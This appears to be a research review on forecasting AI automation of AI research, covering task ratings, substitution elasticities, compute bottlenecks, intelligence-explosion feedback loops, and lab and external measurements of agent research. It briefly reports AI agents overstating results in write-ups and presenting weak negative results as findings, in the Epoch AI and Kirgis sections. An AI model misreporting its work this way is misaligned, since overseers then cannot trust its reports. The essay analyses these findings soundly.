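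Trials are expensive, so the forecaster might test ten of sixty tasks. Choosing them at random within groups, such as engineering and analysis, avoids Frey and Osborne's reliance on clear cases. The forecaster should make extra attempts at tasks that take up many hours or that raters disagree about. In the example, 22 successes in 40 attempts is 55 percent, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. That is close to the median rating of 60 from people and well below the median of 75 from models. If the models' ratings were too high on most of the tested tasks, the forecaster should lower their ratings for similar untested ones.

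To measure how much AI helps people, a trial has to compare work done with and without it. METR's experience suggests collecting the tasks before telling anyone which ones they must do without AI, and counting every refusal.

Ratings also need a date and the version of every model involved. Suppose a forecaster has the newest language model rate the list each year, and the average rises from 40 to 55 percent. The technology may have improved, or the new model may give higher ratings for the same capabilities. Having the new model also rate last year's systems would help separate these explanations. If it rates them at 50 percent instead of 40, only 5 of the 15 points can count as progress.

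## Combining the ratings when some tasks hold up the rest

A forecaster who has rated every task still needs to combine the ratings into one estimate of how much faster research will go. Averaging the ratings, as Eloundou and colleagues did for occupations, works badly if slow tasks hold up fast ones. The forecaster has to judge which tasks will stay slow, for how long, and how much progress on the others can make up for them.

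### What machines lacked in 2013

Frey and Osborne thought machines could do almost any task for which enough data existed, except three kinds. Perception and manipulation were hard because robots struggled to recognize objects in a cluttered room or to recover after dropping one. Creative intelligence was hard because nobody could define the value of an idea precisely enough for a program to use. Social intelligence was hard because it relies on common sense that people can't easily put into words, and programs had failed to pass for human even in text-only contests.

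In 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, Frey and Osborne, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, gave up a good part of this list:

| Bottleneck | What they conceded in 2023 | What they still expected to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence | AI can handle many dealings at a distance, such as negotiating prices with suppliers | Long relationships that depend on trust and meeting in person |
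| Creative intelligence | AI can recombine existing ideas, for instance in a sequel | Conceptual leaps, where nobody can say in advance what to optimize for |
| Perception and manipulation | Better computer vision allows AI to do more perception tasks | Work in cluttered or high-stakes surroundings, such as city traffic |

They judged that perception and manipulation had held up best among the bottlenecks to automation, and now wrote that, as a general rule, "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated". The perception and manipulation bottleneck offers AI researchers little protection, because nearly all their work happens on computers.

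The 2013 paper described how some of these barriers might be overcome. It said that a computer could make subtle jokes if it had a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and a way to test the results. "We now have both," its authors wrote ten years later. The paper also said that software engineers' work might soon be largely computerisable, because algorithms could learn from big databases of code to write programs to a person's specification. Yet it scored software engineers as low risk. The scores depended on nine O\*NET variables, none of which measures how much training data exists for a job.

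Frey and Osborne's 2023 reappraisal became outdated faster than their original study. They suspected that language models were already close to their upper limit, and doubted that companies would use much more computing power to train them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI companies are now spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. AI now also does some creative work. One automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop.

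Frey and Osborne hedged by saying that the old bottlenecks would persist "in the absence of major breakthroughs". But they didn't say what would count as a breakthrough, so almost any advance could excuse a failed forecast. Someone who says today that AI lacks research taste should therefore say until what date they expect this to be true, and what development would end it sooner.

### From task speed-ups to an overall speed-up

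Suppose a forecaster has turned the ratings into speed-ups, such as ten times faster for writing experiment code. If researchers can move freely between tasks, the overall speed-up is

S = (sum of s_i × a_i^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)),

where s_i is a task's initial share of cost, a_i is its speed-up, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The formula follows from a standard way of combining tasks, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also uses.

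The calculation raises each speed-up to the power σ − 1, averages the results using the cost shares as weights, and raises that average to the power 1/(σ − 1). When σ is below 1, the first exponent is negative, so large speed-ups become small numbers and the tasks with the smallest speed-ups dominate the average.

Suppose 80 percent of the work becomes ten times faster and the rest doesn't change:

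| σ | Calculation | Overall speed-up | Share of time then spent on the faster tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / (0.8/10 + 0.2) | 3.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1 / (0.8/√10 + 0.2)² | 4.9 | 56% |
| Approaching 1 | 10^0.8 | 6.3 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 | 8.2 | 98% |

At σ = 0, researchers need every task in fixed proportions. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 28, with 8 spent on the faster tasks and 20 on the rest. At 0.5, they can adjust a little, perhaps by running more experiments and analyzing each one less thoroughly. As σ approaches 1, they keep dividing their time as before and get more from the faster tasks. At 2, they almost abandon the slower tasks because the faster ones are a good enough replacement.

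The last row is the plain average of the speed-ups, so a forecaster who averages them assumes, perhaps without noticing, that tasks can replace one another very easily. METR's estimate of how eight times as much code affects research output uses the third row's assumption, as did Frey and Osborne's economic model, although their figure of 47 percent did not depend on it.

The elasticity matters even more as AI gets faster. If the 80 percent took no time, the overall speed-up would be 5 times at σ = 0, 25 times at σ = 0.5, and unlimited at σ = 1 or above. Progress can therefore be large even when a bottleneck limits it.

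Nobody has measured σ for the tasks inside an AI laboratory. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which gives a speed-up of 5.2 in the example, and allows for anything from 0 to 0.83. The 0.61 comes from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy. *GATE* says that using one constant number for how AI and human labor combine is a considerable simplification, since the real pattern probably varies and will change over time. If AI makes coding ten times faster and coding then takes up a smaller part of researchers' day, σ is probably below 1.

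### When computing power stays fixed

Researchers can switch from coding to analysis, but they can't turn themselves into chips. Suppose AI makes a laboratory's labor 6.3 times as productive, as in the third row, while the computing power available for experiments stays the same. If labor and computing power have equal weight, research output changes by a factor of

(½ × 6.3^((σ−1)/σ) + ½)^(σ/(σ−1)).

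The exponents differ from those in the first formula because the laboratory can't move resources from one input to the other. The σ here describes how easily labor replaces computing power, so it may differ from the σ between tasks.

At σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1. The average of 1/6.3 and 1 is 0.58, and its reciprocal gives a 1.7-fold increase in output. Even infinitely productive labor would only double output in this case. At σ = 2, the exponent is ½. The average of √6.3 and 1 is about 1.75, and squaring it gives a 3.1-fold increase. A tenfold speed-up on most of the work therefore raises output by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.1.

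Equal weights may give labor too much weight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labor has a weight of one third, the two gains fall to 1.4 and 2.3.

Time can be a bottleneck in the same way. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If a laboratory needs six months to produce a new model and spends three of them on the training run, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace. The laboratory could escape this limit by shortening the runs or repeatedly improving one trained model, but there is no direct evidence of how far either method can go.

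### Whether labor can replace computing power

A skilled researcher can save computing power by catching a bug before a run starts, or by designing a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one. One of the main disputes about AI research automation is how much computing power such skill can save.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies' mix of researchers and computing power responded to changes in their relative prices. If companies switch heavily to whichever input becomes cheaper, the two are good substitutes.

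Their estimates conflict, ranging, according to Tadepalli, from perfect complements, where σ is 0, to substitutes, where it is above 1. An example with invented numbers shows how the same data can support both. Suppose computing power becomes four times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies respond by using 16 times as much of it per researcher. Since 16 is 4 squared, σ appears to be 2. But suppose experiments have to grow along with the largest models to be informative, and each now needs 16 times as much computing power. Each researcher then runs as many experiments as before, even though an experiment has become four times more expensive relative to pay. The mix of researchers and experiments hasn't responded to the price, so σ is 0.

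The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that the limited data rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They add that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and may find better ways to do it. Other research suggests that larger experiments may be needed, because small ones would miss any improvements that appear only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found that algorithms for the initial stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest models but only 1.5 in small ones.

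Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. A forecaster should therefore calculate results for both a low and a high σ rather than for a middle value, which neither set of estimates supports.

### Weak links and O-rings

The economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold up the rest "weak links". For example, computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that economic growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

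His argument draws on the history of automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Automation accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. But if σ is below 1, the tasks that people still do make up a growing share of costs and increasingly determine how fast the economy grows.

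This history may be a poor guide to how quickly AI laboratories can automate their work. Tadepalli estimates that the AI work a given amount of computing power can do is growing about 2.5-fold a year, far faster than the machines in Jones and Tonetti's data improved. But Jones's main point doesn't depend on how fast machines improve. Once the tasks people still do limit overall progress, speeding up the automated tasks adds little, and faster progress requires machines to take over more of the remaining tasks.

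Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is only mostly on the beat. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices that add up task ratings overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

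Suppose a researcher divides ten hours equally among five tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the value of the project is the product of the five qualities. A machine then takes over one task and does it equally well. The researcher now has two and a half hours instead of two for each remaining task, so the quality of each rises by 25 percent. The project's value rises by a factor of 1.25^4, or about 2.4. The job would score as 20 percent automated on an exposure index, but the researcher has become more valuable, because every improvement in the remaining tasks now adds more to the project's value.

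Gans and Goldfarb's criticism is about displacement and doesn't imply that AI research will speed up less than ratings suggest. In this example, automating a fifth of the tasks more than doubles the project's value. Forecasters should expect AI to displace fewer researchers than average exposure suggests, but they might have to expect a larger speedup in research.

The order of tasks matters too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found that steps done by AI tend to occur next to one another, and that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. Suppose a project has ten one-hour steps, AI can do five of them almost instantly, and a person needs half an hour to check the work after each unbroken run of AI steps. If the five steps are consecutive, the project takes 5.5 hours. If they alternate with human steps, it takes 7.5. Half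 the work is exposed in both cases, but AI speeds up the project by a factor of 1.8 in the first and 1.3 in the second. An improvement in AI that links two separate chains can therefore matter more than the change in any single task's rating would suggest.

### Whether automation can outrun its bottlenecks

The main reply to Jones is that the human share of the work may shrink quickly enough for weak links not to matter. Davidson, Halperin and others make this argument in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). In their model, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci contrast this result with Jones's in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). Chan, Winter and colleagues add that the model covers automation of both software and hardware research, and that nobody has data on which tasks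 will stay hard to automate.

The speed-up formula shows why the argument could work. At σ = 0.5, the highest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the square of the human share, so it quadruples each time that share halves. It is 25 if people do 20 percent of the work, 100 if they do 10 percent, and 400 if they do 5 percent. Research can therefore keep accelerating without becoming fully automated, as long as the human share falls fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

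Tadepalli tried to measure how fast the human share of the work is falling. He combined the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test, and calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still required people. After removing the part of the trend due to increased computing power, he found that each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human share by a factor of 2.5. With σ at 0.61, each such cut raises the ceiling about elevenfold, while a twofold rise would be enough to sustain the acceleration.

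The 60 percent figure is uncertain. It describes the mix of tasks in METR's test, which may have fewer long tasks than a laboratory does. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates only 30 percent of the remaining work. He also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, whereas METR found that models fail consistently at some of them. The assumption matters especially for research taste, because deciding whether to scale up an experiment might take an experienced researcher ten minutes, and Tadepalli's method would count that decision as automated long ago.

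The last tasks may also take much longer to automate than the first. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models automation driven by data and finds that the human share of tasks eventually falls as a power of time. For example, the share might be 20 percent after four years, 10 percent after eight and 5 percent after sixteen, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before. The model still produces explosive growth, but only when companies can keep adding capital, which a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can't do.

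Cunningham and colleagues describe a related possibility, a temporary growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power that process needs, training would still require half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Progress would look explosive for a while and then slow.

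### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

AI progress will keep accelerating after a single speed-up only if each improvement in AI raises research output enough to produce the next one sooner, even though the easiest ideas are gone. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that continues without additional researchers or chips.

Their test multiplies three numbers and asks whether the result exceeds 1:

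- The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- The second number is the increase in research effort for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for it.
- The response of the index to better algorithms is about 6.5, which means that a threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points.

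For the product to exceed 1, each point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. At exactly that rate, the 7 points gained from tripling efficiency would triple research effort, which is just enough to keep progress at the same pace.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain. They therefore conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it is getting stronger.

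The 9 percent is probably too high, because staff may overestimate their speed-up and because labor is only one input to research. If labor and computing power have equal weight and σ is close to 1, a fourfold gain in labor only doubles research output, which is about 4 percent per point. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. The conclusion that the threshold lies ahead depends on which published growth rate is right.

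Tadepalli's model points to the same uncertainty. In it, an intelligence explosion requires the human share to fall fast enough and AI to do more work with each unit of computing power. Without that gain in efficiency, automating more tasks only spreads the same chips over more work. He estimates that efficiency grows 1.07 times as fast as research input, barely above the required 1. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Knowing the true growth of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing σ would remove only 2 percent.

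σ still matters because it largely determines how much a given amount of automation speeds up research. In Tadepalli's model, σ affects how much the human share holds research back, and his estimates already put that share well clear of its threshold. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, where Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

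Chan, Winter and colleagues consider what would happen after full automation. They cite returns to research of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI. If returns stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Other estimates are lower. Tadepalli lists one of 0.83 for computer chess, and any value below 1 means that progress eventually fades.

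### Telling a shortage of taste from a shortage of chips

Research taste and computing power are the two main candidates for what will hold AI research back. Data could also hold it back, since the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support the current pace beyond 2028. But agents doing AI research can produce some of their own data by testing changes and recording what works.

A shortage of research taste is easy to mistake for a shortage of computing power. Suppose agents propose 1,000 experiments a month, 50 of which would lead to a real improvement, and the laboratory has enough chips to run 100. If the agents choose no better than chance, they find 5 improvements on average and leave 900 proposals waiting. With ten times as many chips, the laboratory could run every proposal and find all 50 improvements, but a researcher who could pick out the right 50 proposals in advance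 would find them with the chips it already has.

A laboratory could find out what is holding it back by letting its best researchers choose 100 experiments from the same list. If they found 40 improvements, poor taste was the bottleneck. If they found only 6, hardly anyone could have chosen better, and the laboratory needs more chips or experiments that use less compute. Experiments on research taste have begun to make such comparisons.

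A laboratory's daily work also offers signs of which bottleneck it faces. If taste is the bottleneck, agents finish many more experiments, but the number of improvements that reach the next model hardly changes, and decisions pile up with a few senior people. If computing power is the bottleneck, experiments that have already been approved wait for chips, and adding agents doesn't shorten the wait. When labor and computing power are poor substitutes, spending should also shift towards chips as AI makes labor cheaper.

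Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. This is easy to do, but doubling is too small a change to reveal much. With equal weights, twice the labor raises output by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and 1.46 if σ is 2, a difference that few managers could judge. Ten times the labor would raise it by a factor of 1.8 or 4.3, respectively. The survey should therefore ask about a tenfold change or, better still, the laboratory should give some randomly chosen teams ten times as many agents.

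A forecaster can then state each bottleneck in a form that events could prove wrong. The dates and thresholds here are invented:

| | Research taste | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Through 2027, senior researchers' choices will yield at least twice as many improvements as agents' choices, using the same chips | Through 2027, ten times as much agent labor with the same chips will yield less than twice as many improvements |
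| What could end it sooner | Training agents on records of past experiments and their results | Small experiments that reliably predict results in the largest models |
| What would count against it | Agents match senior researchers on a shared list of proposals | Teams with more agents but no more chips make at least twice as many improvements |

Both claims could be true at once. If agents learn to choose experiments as well as senior researchers do, research taste will no longer be a bottleneck, but computing power may still be one. The forecaster should then stop counting those choices as human work, but keep computing power fixed in the calculation until there is evidence that labor can replace it.

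## Checking the forecast against measured work in AI laboratories

Economists had to wait years for the employment data they needed to test their exposure scores. AI laboratories log much of what their agents do, so a forecaster can compare ratings with recorded work within months. OpenAI released figures on its own research in September and November 2026, and outside researchers have tested whether AI can carry out research projects alone. The evidence on how much laboratories use AI is good, but the evidence on how much this speeds up progress is much weaker.

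### Agent use at OpenAI

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August the median researcher's use was worth more than $600 a day at the prices outside customers pay, and that the heaviest tenth of users were above $7,000. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the November report, which put the October median at $2,400 and the threshold for the heaviest tenth at $23,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

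Agents' total running time also grew. Before June, it was less than the time people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and by October they ran for 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

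Between August and October, median spending roughly quadrupled while average running time less than doubled. Comparing a median with an average is rough, but the gap suggests that much of the extra money went on more expensive models. OpenAI lists these models as one cause of the increase in spending, along with more activity and changes to the software around the agents. A forecaster who used spending to measure how much research the agents do would have overestimated the growth.

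OpenAI also sorted the tokens (small units of text) its agents produced by the phases of Epoch AI's task list. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the output. This fits the older expectation that engineering would be automated first. But token counts are a poor guide to importance. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens of code and 200 tokens of advice on which project to drop, planning makes up 0.4 percent of its output, however valuable the advice.

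The best sign that agents have taken over work from people comes from OpenAI's internal help desks. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel where they took those questions.

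### How OpenAI judged success

For the September report, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and had an AI classifier judge whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. Success rates generally rose between January and July. The November report used an updated method and estimated how often agents succeeded without human intervention:

| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
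|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In the September data, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs two corrections to finish such a task may still save its user most of a day, so the unaided success rate understates how useful agents are. But it is the right figure for forecasting full automation, because each correction requires a person who understands the work.

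The September analysis also left out sessions with an unclear outcome. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, and the classifier labels 40 as successes, 40 as failures and 20 as unclear. The reported success rate would be 50 percent, but the true rate could be from 40 to 60 percent. The unclear cases probably include a lot of exploratory work, where even the researcher may not know for weeks whether the result was any good.

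OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, which could have moved the figures in either direction. People learn which tasks agents fail at and stop delegating them, which raises the success rate without any improvement in AI. They also trust better agents with harder tasks, which lowers it. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 60 to 80 percent on easy tasks and from 10 to 30 percent on hard ones, while the share of hard tasks rises from 20 to 60 percent. The overall success rate stays at 50 percent.

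OpenAI estimated that, from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs and 25 percent of tasks writing serving code. These rates help show how much the choice of delegated tasks could affect the average. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and agents improved at neither, monitoring's share of the tasks would have to grow by 43 percentage points to raise the average success rate by 23 points. Such a large shift in seven months seems unlikely, though researchers could also have picked easier tasks within each kind. Better models probably explain a good part of the rise, but a forecaster can't tell how much.

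A laboratory could distinguish improvements in agents from improvements in how people delegate to them by giving each new model the same set of past research tasks. The set would slowly become unrepresentative, as an old list of occupations does, but it would remain useful for a year or two.

### From more activity to faster progress

OpenAI's researchers are contributing code faster than before. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Agent use had grown over the same period, but so had the computing power available for experiments, which alone would allow researchers to run more of them. OpenAI's November report lists a capability index as an output, alongside code and experiments. The index is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, but a forecaster couldn't tell from a rise in it whether agents, people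 or chips produced the improvement.

In interviews reported by The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in coming up with ideas would last.

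OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its computing power. If 60 percent of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents make labor 1.67 times as productive (1/0.6). This is far below the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported.

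The answer about computing power makes it possible to estimate the effect on research itself. If output is proportional to labor^a × computing power^(1−a), a team that is indifferent to both trades must satisfy

1.67^a × 0.7^(1−a) = 1.

This gives labor a weight of about 0.41, so agents raise research output by a factor of 1.67^0.41, or 1.23. The result is rough, because the question was hypothetical and people may value colleagues for reasons other than output. Still, even heavy users seem to consider computing power more important than labor. If they are right, faster labor raises research output less than equal weights would imply.

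Staff surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

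Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since provided a broader measure, an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated it on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. The index weights tasks by human working time.

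Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. In one case, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair.

Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46 percent is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. For example, if OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents finished 46 percent of those without help, agents would be completing 23 percent of all such tasks.

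Anthropic's 26 percent, like the estimate that 47 percent of jobs are at high risk, counts everything above a cut-off. More than 90 percent of the work was at least collaborative, so about two thirds of all the work fell between collaborating and leading. If much of that work is just below the cut-off, a slightly more generous evaluator could raise the 26 percent figure a lot.

Some readers have extrapolated the index anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The estimate for near-full automation has less support than the one for mid-2027, because none of the measured work was fully autonomous in August and there is therefore no trend to extrapolate at the top level of the scale.

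The most direct estimate of the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR found that scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall estimate, that progress was about twice as fast as before, is less certain.

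The unreleased models affected this result. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, from Anthropic's Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An outsider who relies on public scores may therefore notice an acceleration late.

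METR judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration, but it had no similar laboratory working without AI for comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most for a longer forecast.

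### Tests of AI doing research alone

Tests outside the laboratories, by contrast, let their designers control the task. The designers usually publish how they judged the results, but the tests cover only a small sample of research work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose answers it could not look up. They asked the papers' own authors to grade the results as they would conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike its training data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for chips, and web access.

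The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, but tested them on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent.

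The agents failed largely through poor judgement. They sent drafts to AI reviewers during the work, and the reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. Over dozens of rounds, none of these reviews recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

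Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both projects in one case out of four. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were so low, and the faults so similar in the repeated run, that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

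Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) got a much more favorable result in *TasteVal*, which focuses on research taste. On eight open-ended research tasks, the AI being tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran them for every AI. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the AI with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as those attempts, and efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

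Researchers have also compared agents and people by cost. They define an "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve equal improvements, with the agent better value below it and the person better value above it. To measure one, they used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that a person needs about 16 hours, costing roughly $2,500, to make training 1 percent faster.

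Each agent then spent more than $10,000, mostly on experiments. The improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when the researchers reran the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but no agent had an expenditure horizon above about $3,000, which corresponds to a gain of 1.2 percent. The researchers thought their setup wasted money on experiments, but they doubted that a cheaper one would have produced much larger gains.

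In November, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but found none of the AI-designed tests useful. A design that narrowly passes may therefore still be of no use to a laboratory.

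### Why the tests disagree

*TasteVal* suggests that AI already chooses experiments better than experts do, while Kirgis and colleagues blame poor judgement for the failure of whole projects. Newer models could explain some of the difference. If efficiency on *TasteVal* doubles every three months, the best models in July would have been about 1.15 times as efficient as the experts, and Opus 4.8 may have been below that. But if the tests measured the same ability, a model near expert level should have done better than two clear rejections.

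The choice of task explains more, because the tests left different parts of the research to the AI:

| Test | What people supplied | What the AI had to do |
|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | A question and an agent to run the experiments | Choose experiments and interpret them |
| NanoGPT speedrun | A working program and a clear measure of speed | Find improvements that others had missed |
| Epoch AI's test | A human result to match | Invent a new method |
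| Kirgis and colleagues | A broad question | Decide what would answer it, do the work and recognize when it had failed |
| METR's design task | A request for a useful test | Judge what researchers would find useful |

AI did best at choosing experiments efficiently once people had set the question, and worst at judging whether the result was worth having. How easily someone can check the answer also matters. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to improve faster around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, though, because success was measurable in Epoch AI's own test and the models still fell far short of the human method.

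The tests also hold AI to different standards. *TasteVal* compared it with experts recruited for the test, whereas Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI compared it with human work that had succeeded. Plenty of human attempts fail, and a good researcher given six days might not have written an acceptable paper on either question. The latter two tests show that agents can't yet replace a successful project that took people months, but not that agents are worse than the average researcher over the same few days.

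Earlier successes with AI-written papers conflict less with these rejections than they seem to. Kirgis and colleagues describe an automated system that submitted three papers to a workshop, where one scored above the acceptance threshold. Reviewing is noisy, and when a major conference had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. If a system submitted ten papers, each with a 15 percent chance of acceptance, it would have an 80 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. A forecaster should therefore ask how many papers the developers submitted.

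### Whether laboratories follow the older pattern

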